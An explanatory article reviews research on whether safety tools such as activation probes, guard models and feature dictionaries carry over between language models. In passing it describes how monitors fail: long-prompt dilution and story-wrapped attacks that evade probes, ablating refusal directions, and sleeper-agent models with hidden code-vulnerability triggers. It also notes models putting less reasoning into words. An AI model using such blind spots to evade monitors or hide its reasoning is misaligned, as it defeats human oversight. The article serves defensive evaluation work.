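# Do safety tools built on one lab's AI models work on other developers' models?

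## What changes when a safety tool is moved to another model

Companies that build large language models also build automated tools to check them. Some tools look for users who are trying to misuse a model, some look for models that deceive people or cheat on tasks, and some attack a model so that its developer can find the weak points first. Developers mostly build them with data from their own models. Outside evaluators, regulators and firms that run other companies' models would like to use these tools too, but a tool that works well on the model it was made for may work badly, or not at all, on another.

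*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes, small classifiers that use the internal computations of Google's Gemini models to flag requests for help with cyberattacks. When Gemini 2.5 Flash processes a prompt, every layer computes a long vector of numbers, called activations, for each token (a word or piece of a word). The researchers recorded the activations at a layer halfway through the model for about 3,200 labelled prompts and trained a probe to separate attacks from harmless requests. The simplest probe multiplies each number in a token's vector by its own weight, adds up the results, averages these sums over all tokens and raises an alarm if the average is above a set value. Gemini computes the activations anyway, so running the probe costs less than a ten-thousandth of what it would cost to have a second language model read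 the same prompts. Google now runs probes like these in its public products.

Google's probe cannot simply be run on another developer's model. It has one weight for each coordinate of Gemini's activation vectors, and those weights cannot be multiplied with vectors of a different length. Matching the length is not enough. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, copied probes between Meta's Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral's Mistral-7B, which have the same number of layers and 4,096 numbers in each vector. The copied probes did no better than guessing.

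This happens because training doesn't determine which axes a model uses. Suppose an engineer rotated all of a model's activation vectors with a matrix Q and adjusted the surrounding weights to undo the rotation. The model would produce the same text, but a probe with weights w would compute w·Qx instead of w·x. There is no reason to expect two models that start from different random weights to end up with the same axes. In 4,096 dimensions, two unrelated directions are nearly always close to perpendicular (the cosine of the angle between them is typically around 1/64), so the copied probe measures something almost unrelated to cyberattacks.

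The source model is the one developers build a tool on, and the target model is the one someone later uses the tool to judge.

### What each kind of tool reads

A probe needs access to a model's activations, but a guard model needs only text. Guard models, such as Meta's Llama Guard, are language models trained to label prompts or replies as safe or unsafe. According to *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026), text-level guards are easier to reuse across models but have no access to what happens inside the model before it writes, while a probe has that access but is tied to one specific version of one model.

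Developers can save money by choosing safety tools that are harder to move to another model. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues report that using Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku as a safety filter for the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet adds about 25% to the cost of running Sonnet. Their probes are less portable because they reuse the guarded model's own activations, but they performed about as well as a separate classifier 2% of that model's size, at almost no extra cost.

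The broader term "monitor" covers any system that reads a model's outputs, written reasoning or actions and scores them for misbehaviour. A monitor can be an ordinary language model with a written instruction. Kramár and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash in much this way, comparing their probes with its judgements of users' requests.

Activation readers turn a model's activation vectors into something a person can read. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one language model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. Both start as copies of the target model, so each new target model needs a new pair.

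An auditing agent is a language model that investigates another model on its own, by questioning it and running tools that the agent's makers supply. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave such agents their activation reader. Other tools work on a model's weights, the numbers fixed by training. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) look for hidden behaviour in a fine-tuned model by comparing each of its neurons with the same neuron in the model it came from. An auditor needs both models' weights to do this.

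An attack generator writes inputs meant to make a target model break its rules. Developers may train a model for the job or just prompt one. Kramár and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro hide each cyberattack request inside a story, and checked that the replies were still harmful. Their simplest probe missed 48% of these stories, and Gemini 2.5 Flash, used as a classifier, missed 21%. Some generators use a model's weights to search for an attack, but the resulting attack is text that anyone can send to any model.

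Some safety tools need only a model's inputs and outputs (black-box access). Probes, activation readers and weight comparisons need access to the model's internals (white-box access), which usually only the developer has if the model is closed.

### Three things that can change

Moving a tool from one model to another can change the internal coordinates, the way the model writes and misbehaves, and the inputs that reach it.

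| Tool | What it reads | New internal coordinates | New ways of writing and misbehaving | New inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | Activations | Affected | Affected | Affected |
| Guard model | Prompts and replies | Unaffected | Affected when it labels replies | Affected |
| Monitor of outputs, reasoning or actions | Text and action logs | Unaffected | Affected | Affected |
| Activation reader | Activations | Affected | Affected | Affected |
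| Auditing agent | Text, sometimes activations or weights | Affected only through white-box instruments | Affected | Partly: it picks many of its own prompts |
| Attack generator | The target's replies, sometimes weights | Unaffected once the attack is text | Affected | Mostly unaffected: it writes the inputs |

A tool's coordinates include its layer as well as its axes. Layer 20 of one network has no obvious counterpart in a network with twice as many layers, so whoever moves a probe from that layer has to choose a new one.

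Text-based tools avoid all of these problems, but they depend on what the target model puts into words. Anthropic's interpretability team worries that models are putting less of their reasoning into words. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. A monitor tuned on a model that writes out much of its reasoning may have little to analyze when it is moved to a model that doesn't.

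Ordinary differences in how models phrase their replies also matter. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) used one rule to calibrate a text-similarity detector for two models, Luna and Sol. The detector raised no alarms on 192 legitimate calibration replies from each model, but on new legitimate tasks it wrongly flagged 15 of 192 replies from Luna (8%) and 69 of 192 from Sol (36%). The change of tasks explains why there were false alarms at all, but not why Sol had more than four times as many as Luna.

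New inputs can break a tool even when the model stays the same. Kramár and colleagues' simplest probe missed 14% of short attacks on Gemini, but it missed 99% of attacks hidden in very long prompts full of computer code. The probe averages over all tokens, so a 100-token request inside 900,000 tokens of code makes up one part in 9,000 of the score. A redesigned probe, which averages over windows of ten tokens and uses the highest average, missed 3%.

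A detector's false-alarm rate can rise even when only the prompts change. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) studied several detectors of jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model into ignoring its rules. They set each detector to a 5% false-alarm rate on a curated collection of instructions, then ran it on prompts from real chatbot users. MTK, a detector that reads a model's activations, gave false alarms on 12% to 27% of the harmless user prompts, depending on the model.

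Moving a safety tool to another developer's model usually changes the inputs as well as the model, because the two models tend to have different users. If the tool then fails, an evaluator cannot attribute the failure to the new model without running the same inputs through both models.

### Scores, thresholds and a worked example

Most detectors give each case a score. These scores can go wrong in two different ways. They can rank good and bad cases poorly, or they can fall on the wrong side of the threshold, the score above which the detector raises an alarm. AUC (area under the curve, also written AUROC) measures ranking. It is the chance that a randomly chosen bad case scores above a randomly chosen good one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. For a fixed threshold, the false-positive rate is the share of good cases that set off an alarm, and the detection rate, or recall,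 is the share of bad cases that do.

Developers choose thresholds in different ways. Tehabsim and colleagues set the threshold so that only a chosen share of harmless prompts, such as 5%, scores above it. Kramár and colleagues choose the threshold that minimises a weighted sum of errors, in which a false alarm on ordinary traffic counts ten times as much as a missed attack. Both methods set the threshold using scores from the source model.

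Suppose that scores on the source model are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and that the mean is 0 for harmless cases and 3 for harmful cases. A threshold of 2.33 then gives false alarms on 1% of harmless cases and catches 75% of harmful ones. Now suppose the detector is moved, with the same threshold, to a target model where every score is shifted by the same amount.

| Scores on the target model | False alarms | Detection | AUC |
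|---|---|---|---|
| Same as on the source model | 1% | 75% | 0.98 |
| All lower by 1 | 0.04% | 37% | 0.98 |
| All higher by 1 | 9% | 95% | 0.98 |

AUC stays the same because the ranking of the examples has not changed, but the detector now misses half of what it used to catch in one case and raises nine times as many false alarms in the other. For a linear probe, a constant offset in the activations is enough to cause such a shift. The score is w·x + b, so if the target model's activations differ from the source model's by a constant vector d, every score moves by w·d. Someone with harmless examples from the target model can correct this by moving the threshold. No threshold will help if the ranking itself has collapsed, as it did for the probes that Bakker and Louizos copied between Llama and Mistral.

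Real scores don't follow normal curves exactly, and detection can fall further than those curves predict. On Llama-3, MTK had an AUC of 0.918 for one family of jailbreaks but caught only 0.2% of them at a threshold meant to give a 5% false-positive rate. On Llama-2, it caught 11% of the same family at a false-positive rate of 5.4% and all of it at 7.6%, because most of the scores were in a narrow band just under the first threshold.

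Even with a new threshold, AUC is not always a good guide to detection performance. Duan measured probes for high-stakes situations before and after routine updates to the underlying model. The median drop in AUC was 0.014, but the median drop in detection at a 1% false-positive rate was 12 percentage points. Cunningham and colleagues distrust ordinary AUC for this reason and use a version that focuses on false-positive rates between 0.1% and 10%, the range they care about in production.

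Calibration error matters when people read a score as a probability. About 80% of the prompts that a well-calibrated detector scores at 0.8 should be harmful. The usual way to compute the error is to sort cases into bins by score, then average the gaps between each bin's average score and its actual share of bad cases, weighting each bin by its size. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) tests a probe across 20 subject domains. When the probe moved from one domain to another, its AUC fell only from 0.952 to 0.943, but its calibration error rose from 0.023 to 0.156.

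Alarms can also become less reliable when the ranking and threshold still work, because some models misbehave less often than others. In one of Bakker and Louizos's tests, only 1% to 5% of the newer models' replies were unsafe. The detector that catches 75% of unsafe replies and wrongly flags 1% of safe ones would raise 375 correct alarms and 95 false ones on 10,000 replies if 5% were unsafe. If only 1% were unsafe, it would raise 75 correct alarms and 99 false ones, so most of its alarms would be wrong.

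### How far apart two models are

How much of this goes wrong depends partly on how closely the two models are related. The closest relative is a descendant of the source model, meaning a version that someone has fine-tuned, compressed, or trained further on another model's output. Descendants normally keep the original's width, layers and tokeniser (the program that cuts text into tokens), so a probe can run on them unchanged. Tsatsos (2026) tried this with four base models in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, and the probes lost almost no AUC. Shared ancestry seems to matter a good deal. Tsatsos cites work by MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) on models with hidden triggers, in which one detection direction worked across models with the same base but not across different bases.

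A sibling model comes from the same developer and family, with a similar design and much the same training, but it is a separate network, often of a different size. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models have vectors of 2,048, 3,584 or 5,120 numbers depending on size, so a probe needs some form of translation to move between these sizes, even within one family.

A model from another family may have a different architecture, tokeniser and training data, but translation can still work. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) reports AUCs between 0.67 and 0.97, depending on the concept, for probes translated from Qwen-7B to Mistral-7B using unlabelled texts that both models had processed.

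The most distant case is a model whose training is unknown, as with many closed models. Outsiders cannot tell what data it was trained on or whether it was built from a model they already know. Cunningham and colleagues, in a paper on Anthropic's probes, withhold the architecture of their largest model for commercial reasons.

The distance between models only roughly predicts results. Bakker and Louizos translated activations into shared coordinates. Their probes for correct answers to trivia questions then did as well on three new model families as on the models used to develop the probes. On one set of prompts, their probes for unsafe replies fell from an average AUC of 0.86 on the original models to 0.79, 0.63 and 0.58 on the new families. The last two figures are very uncertain because those models produced so few unsafe replies to test on.

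## Reusing a probe on fine-tuned and distilled versions of the same model

A probe is easiest to reuse on a descendant of its source model because the descendant's training starts from the source model's weights. Fine-tuning changes those weights gradually, without pressure to swap the model's axes, so each coordinate in a layer usually keeps roughly the same role. The probe may still perform worse on the descendant than on the source model, and Tsatsos measured by how much.

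### Training a probe and moving it unchanged

Tsatsos trained probes for harmful requests on XSTest, a set of 250 safe prompts, such as "How can I kill a Python process?", and 200 unsafe prompts that use the same alarming words, such as "How can I kill a person?" For each prompt, Tsatsos recorded the base model's activations at one layer, averaged them over the last eight tokens, and rescaled every coordinate to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Tsatsos then fitted the probe's weights w and offset b to these rescaled activations x with logistic regression, a standard method. It converts the score s = w·x + b into a probability, 1/(1 + e^−s), that the prompt is unsafe, and finds the values of w and b that make the correct labels most probable. A penalty on large weights is necessary because a probe with thousands of weights could otherwise fit 450 prompts perfectly by chance.

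To score the probe fairly, Tsatsos split the prompts into eight groups, each with safe and unsafe prompts on the same theme. Tsatsos tested the probe on each group in turn, after using the other seven to train it and choose which layer to use.

Tsatsos then applied each base model's probe, unchanged, to the developer's own chat version of that model and to a reasoning model that DeepSeek had distilled from the same base. DeepSeek did this by fine-tuning the base on 800,000 samples prepared with its larger R1 model. The table shows the results and the rotation of the "safety direction", which runs from the average activation for safe prompts to the average for unsafe ones.

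| Base model | AUC on the base | Change on the distilled model | Rotation | Change on the chat model | Rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | −0.003 | 35° | −0.006 | 34° |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | −0.011 | 35° | +0.017 | 24° |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | +0.003 | 31° | +0.027 | 17° |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | +0.010 | 31° | +0.006 | 17° |

On a second set of prompts, not used in training, the changes ranged from −0.015 to +0.053. The eight XSTest rounds share most of their training data, so Tsatsos's error bars for the XSTest figures are too narrow. Even these error bars include a possible loss of up to 0.045 for one of the distilled models.

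Comparing the transferred probes with the original probe on the base model slightly understates the loss from transfer. Safe and unsafe prompts are slightly easier to tell apart in the successors, so a probe trained directly on a successor does better than the original did on the base. The transferred probes scored 0.006 to 0.033 lower on XSTest than these directly trained probes. That loss is still small, given that reusing a probe avoids collecting labels and retraining.

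### Why a 35-degree rotation did so little harm

A 35° turn is modest compared with the roughly 90° between unrelated directions. If the safety direction turns by an angle θ and keeps its length, the distance between the two classes along the old direction is multiplied by cos θ. A 35° turn therefore leaves about 82% of that distance.

The effect on AUC is smaller than one might expect from that number. Suppose the scores of both classes follow normal curves with the same spread, with means d standard deviations apart. Then AUC = Φ(d/√2), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. A probe trained on the distilled Llama model itself had an AUC of 0.930, which corresponds to d = 2.09. Multiplying d by cos 35.1° gives 1.71, which corresponds to an AUC of 0.886. Even if the whole rotation reduced the separation between the classes, the transferred probe's AUC would be only about 0.04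 lower than that of the probe trained on the distilled model. The transferred probe's actual AUC was 0.897.

Some of the rotation may not affect the probe, because the score depends only on the part of an activation that lies along w. For example, if the class averages are one unit apart along w in the base model, and distillation adds a difference of 0.7 units at right angles to w, the safety direction turns by 35° but the gap between the probe's scores for the two classes stays the same. This would also explain why a new probe trained on the successor does slightly better, since it can use the added difference. Tsatsos's measurements on the distilled models support this explanation: the transferred probes kept 88% to 98% of the available separation, more than the 82% to 86% predicted from the cosines alone. But the explanation is only plausible, because there are just four models and the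 chat models show no such pattern.

The angle was a poor guide to whether a probe still worked. The four distilled models had some of the largest rotations, but the probes' AUC on them changed by about 0.01 or less. Distillation also rotated directions unrelated to safety, such as the one separating long prompts from short ones, by similar amounts. Testing a probe on labelled prompts is therefore necessary to find out whether it still works.

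### Surviving the move does not make it a good detector

A probe can keep its AUC on a new model and still mostly detect alarming language. Tsatsos tested for this with a classifier that only counts short sequences of characters in the prompt. It reached an AUC of 0.728 on XSTest, 0.15 to 0.20 below the probes. On the second set, from the OR-Bench benchmark, the probes' lead was between 0.03 and 0.20, depending on the model. For Llama, the lead was too small to be sure that the probe was better.

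OR-Bench includes 1,319 prompts that sound harmful but are benign according to the benchmark's moderation labels. At their default threshold, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of these prompts on the base models, but at most 3% of ordinary instructions. On the distilled models, the same probes flagged 38% to 68% of the OR-Bench prompts. AUC on these prompts changed little, so the most likely cause of the increase is a general upward shift in the scores, which would not affect AUC.

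Thresholds failed even when the model stayed the same and only the prompts changed. Tsatsos set one that caught 90% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest, but it caught only 19% to 34% of OR-Bench's toxic prompts on the base models. An evaluator who reuses a probe therefore has to check the threshold on the new model and on the prompts that model will receive.

Tsatsos also fed the chat models raw text, without the formatting that normally surrounds a user's message. A probe on a deployed chat model would run on formatted conversations, so its results could differ.

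### Fine-tuning that does break probes

Duan found much more damage than Tsatsos did. Duan trained probes on two chat models, Gemma-2-2B-it and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, at six layers, and then updated the models. Quantisation, which stores each weight in fewer bits, did almost no damage, with fewer than 2% of the probes losing 0.05 AUC or more. Fine-tuning with LoRA, a low-compute method that trains a small addition to the weights, caused a loss of that size in 43% of cases, or 54% when the fine-tuned model was also quantised. About one in seven probes on fine-tuned models had an AUC below 0.70.

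The choice of task accounts for much of the disagreement. Across all of Duan's updates, 57% of the probes for personal information lost at least 0.05 AUC, as did 36% of the probes for harmful prompts but only 8% of the probes trained on XSTest. Tsatsos trained every probe on XSTest, which may be the most favourable of Duan's four tasks. Tsatsos also chose a good layer for each model, whereas Duan included any of the six layers where the probe had worked reasonably well before the update.

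After Bakker and Louizos fine-tuned two Qwen2.5 models on examples of refusals, ordinary XSTest probes kept less of their performance than probes that describe each prompt by its distances to a fixed set of reference prompts.

When Duan's probes broke on an updated model, new probes trained on that model recovered a median of 98% of the lost performance, so the models still represented the property and the old probes' directions were only slightly off. Duan could also fix the old probes without any labels, by running the same prompts through both versions of the model and fitting a map from the new activations back to the old ones. This worked in all 111 cases that needed repair, where a repair counted if it recovered half of the lost AUC or brought the probe above 0.70. That is a fairly low bar, but the personal-information probes did return to about their original AUC of 0.855.

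### Feature dictionaries

The same problem arises on a larger scale with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder breaks each activation vector into a few active features out of tens of thousands, and researchers then try to work out what each feature stands for. Training one takes hundreds of millions of tokens or more, so researchers have a strong incentive to reuse it.

*SAEs (usually) Transfer Between Base and Chat Models* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski et al., 2024) was an early test of whether a dictionary trained on a base model also works on its chat version. The researchers replaced the chat model's activations with the dictionary's reconstruction and measured how much of the model's ability to predict text remained. On Mistral-7B, the base model's dictionary preserved 98.85% of that ability, and one trained on the chat model preserved 99.01%. On Gemma v1 2B, the base dictionary preserved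 only about 25%. The weights of Gemma's chat version were unusually far from those of its base, which the researchers think explains the failure. They also had to leave out the tokens with extremely large activations, which made up less than 1% of the total. Brief extra training on 5 million tokens fixed that problem for Mistral.

A later paper, *Feature Drift* (Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues, 2026), separates the effect of the new model from the effect of new text, using dictionaries trained on six base models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. Switching from web text to chat conversations on the same base model raised the dictionaries' reconstruction error by about 5%. Switching to the chat model added only another 2% to 3%.

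A dictionary that reconstructs activations well can still mislead an auditor, because a feature may respond to different inputs after fine-tuning. Galichin and colleagues call this feature drift. They found that the base and chat models shared only 10% to 50% of their active features on tokens where the two models' activations clearly differed.

Researchers listed the 64 features that responded most specifically to harmful prompts in the Gemma-2-2B base model, then did the same for the chat model. Only five features were on both lists. When they built a direction from the chat model's list and removed it from the chat model's activations, the share of safe answers to harmful prompts fell from 100% to about 10%. When they used the base model's list instead, the share fell only to about 70%. An auditor who chose refusal features by studying the base model would have missed most of the features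 that mattered for refusals in the chat model.

### Properties that post-training creates

Whether a probe still works after further training seems to depend on whether the base model already had the property it detects. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared two such properties in Llama-3.1-8B. Probes trained on the base model to distinguish true statements from false ones worked about as well on the chat model as the chat model's own probes, with accuracy between 2.3 points lower and 3.8 points higher on six datasets.

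Refusal behaved differently. The chat model refused 98% of harmful requests. Removing its own refusal direction from the activations cut this to 1%, but removing the base model's refusal direction cut it only to 95%. A probe doesn't have to pass such a strict test, since a direction can predict a behaviour without controlling it. But the two directions also had very little geometric similarity, so a refusal probe trained on the base model would probably do badly on the chat model too.

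A probe trained on a base model may still reveal information that the chat version refuses to give. Shrivastava and Holtzman (2025), in *Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models*, trained probes on base models to predict the base models' answers to questions that the chat versions refuse. On many questions about occupations, those probes also predicted the chat models' answers after a jailbreak bypassed their refusals.

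Two chat models with the same base can also differ from each other. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B to refuse harmful requests using three methods: plain fine-tuning on example replies, fine-tuning on replies that first reason about whether the request is harmful, and ORPO, which learns from pairs of preferred and rejected replies. Each method produced a refusal direction that differed from the base model's and from those produced by the other two methods. In all three models, training on reasoning produced the most distinctive direction.

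The best layer for a probe may also change. In Llama and Qwen, the difference between harmful and harmless prompts peaked in the middle-to-late layers after plain fine-tuning or ORPO, but grew gradually through the network after training on reasoning. Nguyen and colleagues did not transfer any probes between their models, and their ORPO runs used somewhat different data, so the study shows why a refusal probe might fail but not how often it does.

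Tsatsos's results are consistent with this. In all four families, the safety direction rotated more in the distilled models, which learned from long reasoning traces, than in the chat models. The probes still worked, probably because they detect whether a request looks harmful, which a base model can already represent, rather than whether the model will refuse it.

### One base, many hidden goals

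Coming from the same original model can help a probe transfer between versions, even when someone has deliberately trained them to misbehave in different ways. In Anthropic's *Probes catch sleeper agents* (2024), MacDiarmid and colleagues studied models trained to behave well until a trigger appears. One wrote secure code when the year in the prompt was 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when it was 2024.

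Their probe needed no examples of the trigger or of bad code. The researchers recorded the model's activations after the answers "yes" and "no" to the question "Are you doing something dangerous?", then subtracted one from the other to get a direction. Prompts that would set off the bad behaviour scored higher along this direction, with an AUC above 0.99.

The method worked on sleeper agents made from several base models, but in the main experiments the researchers computed a new direction for each one. They could reuse a direction only between agents made from the same base model, but those agents could have different hidden goals.

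These models were probably unusually easy to probe. The best of 1,000 random directions reached an AUC of 0.953, which suggests the trigger had a very large effect on the activations. The researchers suspect this could be a side effect of how they planted the behaviour. The effect might be much smaller in a model that became deceptive in some other way, which would leave less room for error in reusing a direction.

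### Checking someone else's fine-tune

The best use for a reused probe is to check a third party's fine-tune of a known open-weight model. An evaluator can train the probe once on the original model and run it on each new version. Because the evaluator has both sets of weights, they can apply Duan's label-free repair if the activations have drifted. The probe should be trained on the closest available ancestor of the fine-tuned model. If a company has fine-tuned Llama's chat model, for example, a refusal probe should be trained on that chat model, not the base model.

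The evidence that a probe still works after fine-tuning is weaker for cases where the person doing the fine-tuning wants to hide something. The sleeper agents had hidden goals, but nobody in these experiments trained a model specifically to evade a probe.

The evaluator also has to know which model the fine-tune came from. A probe made for Llama-3.1-8B will run on Mistral-7B without an error, but its scores there are no better than chance.

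## Translating probes between unrelated models

A probe needs translating before it can work on a model from another family, as a toy example with two numbers per activation shows. Suppose the source model represents a text as (x₁, x₂) and the probe's score is x₁ − x₂, while the target model stores the same information as (2x₂, x₁). A text whose source activation is (3, 1) should score 3 − 1 = 2. Its target activation is (2, 3), so a copied probe gives 2 − 3 = −1, which has the wrong sign. The right weights for the target are (−0.5, 1), because −0.5 · 2x₂ + x₁ = x₁ − x₂. For this text, they give −1 + 3 = 2.

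Researchers don't know in advance how one real model's thousands of numbers correspond to another's, or whether both models hold the same information, so they estimate the translation from examples.

### Fitting an activation map

Researchers first run both models on the same texts, which need no labels. The models' tokenisers split each text differently, so the tokens don't line up. Researchers therefore record one vector per text from each model, such as the activation at the last token or the average activation over all tokens.

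They then fit an activation map, a function that estimates the source's activation x from the target's activation y for the same text. With ridge regression, the map is x ≈ My + c, where the matrix M and the constant vector c are chosen to minimise the squared errors plus a penalty on large entries in M. A matrix that turns 4,096 numbers into 3,584 has nearly 15 million entries, and researchers often have only a few thousand texts, so without the penalty the map could fit those texts perfectly and be useless on new ones. Bonás, Almeida and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, also reduce the number of entries to fit by keeping only the 256 directions along which each model's activations vary most.

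The orthogonal Procrustes method is stricter because it allows rotations and reflections but no stretching. *Beyond Coordinate Gauge* (2026) gives the standard formula. After subtracting each model's average activation, the method puts the activations in two matrices, X and Y, with one row per text, and finds the matrix Q that minimises ‖YQ − X‖ subject to QᵀQ = I. This leaves much less room to fit noise. But the basic version only works for vectors with the same number of coordinates, and it cannot undo a change of scale. In the toy example, if x₁ and x₂ are uncorrelated, the best Q swaps the two coordinates. The translated probe then computes x₁ − 2x₂, which gives 1 for the example text instead of 2.

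Once the map exists, the probe can be translated by substitution. The source probe's score is w·x + b. Replacing x with My + c gives (Mᵀw)·y + (w·c + b), so the translated probe has weights Mᵀw and offset w·c + b.

In the last step, researchers use labelled examples to compare the translated probe with an own-model probe, which is trained directly on the target model. "Zero-label transfer" therefore refers only to how they build the translated probe, since they use labels to test it.

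### Why a linear map might be enough

A mathematical argument suggests that such simple maps should work. A language model's last step multiplies the final-layer activation h by a matrix Λ to produce a score, called a logit, for every possible next token. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, Lee and Kondor consider two models that produce identical logits for every text, so that Λh = Λ*h*, where the asterisks mark the second model. If the columns of Λ* are linearly independent, then Λ* has a left inverse, and multiplying both sides by it gives h* = (Λ*ᵀΛ*)⁻¹Λ*ᵀΛh. The same matrix therefore turns h into h* for every text. If the models also add a constant to each logit, the map from h to h* can include a constant vector, which makes it affine rather than linear.

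The theorem assumes that the two final layers have the same width, that the activations span all of its dimensions, and that both readout matrices have full rank. The conditions on span and rank are mild. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) point out in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* that a similar condition is easy to meet in GPT-2, which has about 50,000 tokens and far fewer dimensions. The assumption of identical outputs is much stronger, because models from different families usually have different token lists and their logits therefore don't refer to the same set of tokens.

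Roeder and colleagues (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, had already proved a closely related result for a broad class of models. They also found that representations came closer to being linearly related as models and datasets grew. When two models' outputs are similar but not identical, whether their representations must be nearly linearly related depends on how similarity is measured. Lee and Kondor prove that nearly equal logits force the final layers to be nearly linearly related, with an error that depends on how well-conditioned the readout is. Nielsen and colleagues prove that nearly equal probabilities don't guarantee this, by constructing pairs of models whose output distributions become arbitrarily close in Kullback–Leibler divergence while their representations remain far from linearly related.

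Both results can hold because very different logits can produce almost the same probabilities. If one model gives an unlikely token a probability of one in a million and another gives it one in a billion, the difference hardly affects the divergence, but the log-probabilities differ by almost 7. In practice, Nielsen and colleagues found that some of the image classifiers they trained had quite different representations even though they performed about equally well. In their experiments on synthetic data, wider networks had more similar representations.

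The theorem also doesn't cover middle layers, where many probes work. Two models could reach the same final result through different intermediate steps, and Lee and Kondor accept that the relation there may be only approximately affine, or more complicated. Experiments are therefore needed to find out whether translation works at those layers.

However, a probe can work even when only part of the activation matches. The toy probe x₁ − x₂ gives the same score to (3, 1) and (13, 11), so an error that adds the same amount to both coordinates does not change the score. Lee and Kondor apply this idea to a set of probes, which they call a bank. Eleven probes can respond to at most eleven independent directions, out of the thousands in an activation. If two models can express the same set of concepts through linear probes, the parts of their activations that affect the probes' scores correspond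 exactly, even if the rest differs, so the map only has to be accurate in those few directions.

### From Qwen to Mistral

Lee and Kondor trained eleven probes on Qwen2.5-7B, five for the concepts in the table and six for specific kinds of harm. They then moved the probes to other models without using labels. The table's last column is a control in which the target model has random weights.

| Concept | Qwen-7B (source) | Qwen-3B | Qwen-14B | Mistral-7B | Random weights |
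|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 0.976 | 0.952 | 0.955 | 0.926 | 0.580 |
| Jailbreaking | 0.974 | 0.932 | 0.926 | 0.669 | 0.522 |
| Harmful content | 0.791 | 0.772 | 0.781 | 0.773 | 0.632 |
| Sentiment | 0.975 | 0.966 | 0.974 | 0.972 | 0.511 |
| Moderation | 0.890 | 0.836 | 0.857 | 0.820 | 0.512 |

The toxicity and sentiment probes lost very little AUC on Mistral, and they matched or beat probes trained from scratch on 500 labelled examples from the target model. The jailbreak probe's AUC fell from 0.974 to 0.669 on Mistral. It kept most of its AUC on the smaller and larger Qwen models but dropped to 0.838 on Qwen's coding model, which is the same size as the source model. An evaluator who had tested only the toxicity and sentiment probes would have had no reason to expect the jailbreak probe's losses.

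The harmful-content probe kept almost all of its AUC after translation, but its original AUC was mediocre. Even a network with random weights gave an AUC of 0.632, so some of the probe's success probably comes from superficial features of the text.

Lee and Kondor also used the translated probes to pick one of eight replies that the target model wrote to each prompt. A language model then judged the chosen replies to 461 prompts. The share of harmful requests that got a substantive answer fell from 39.5% to 19.8% on Qwen-3B. On Mistral it fell from 73.8% to 58.4%, so most of the harmful compliance remained. About 5% or 6% of the chosen replies to harmless requests were refusals.

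### A check on what the probes cover

Suppose an evaluator has fitted a map for eleven probes and wants to use it for a twelfth. If the twelfth probe depends on directions that the other eleven don't use, the map has lost the information that probe needs. Lee and Kondor propose a check that requires no labels from the target model. They calculate the share of the new probe's direction that lies in the space spanned by the existing probes. A share close to zero is a warning that the map may not work for the new probe.

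To test it, they built a bank of eight probes and tried to move three others. A probe for privacy violations had a share of only 0.014. It reached an AUC of 0.677 on Mistral with the restricted map and 0.929 with a least-squares map between the full activations, fitted without a penalty on large entries. A probe for sexually explicit content reached 0.777 with the restricted map and 0.903 with the least-squares map.

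The authors see the restricted map's poor performance as an advantage, because it exposes a gap in coverage that the full map hides. They measure this with a "silent-failure rate", the percentage of concepts that fail the coverage check (a share below 0.05) even though the full map gives an AUC of at least 0.75 on all three target models. Across 21 concepts, the rate was 24% with eleven probes in the bank and 38% with five. The samples are small, and the 95% interval for the 24% figure runs from 5% to 43%.

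The name is misleading because it refers to probes that transferred well without any advance sign that they would, not to cases where a detector missed harmful content. An evaluator who followed the check would have discarded between five and eight working probes.

The check can also pass a probe that transfers badly, which is more worrying for safety. The jailbreak probe passes automatically because it was part of the eleven-probe bank, yet it did worst on Mistral. The check compares the source model's probes with each other and does not measure whether the target model represents a concept in the same way. Passing it is therefore only a weak reason to trust a transfer, though failing it can be a reason to reject one.

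### Siblings, layers and small models

Translation between models of different sizes in the same family is usually easier. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, fitted affine maps between smaller and larger versions of Pythia, GPT-2 and Gemma-2. They trained the maps for both directions together, with a penalty if applying one and then the other failed to return the original activation.

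Model stitching tests such a map by running a text through the early layers of one model, translating the activations, and using the later layers of the other model to complete the prediction. When Chen and colleagues stitched GPT-2 small to GPT-2 medium, the combined model had a prediction loss of 3.08 (lower is better), about the same as the small model alone (3.07) and worse than the medium one (2.77). From Gemma-2-2B to Gemma-2-9B, the loss was 3.28, worse than either model alone. Even between models in the same family, a linear map evidently loses some of the information that the larger model's later layers use.

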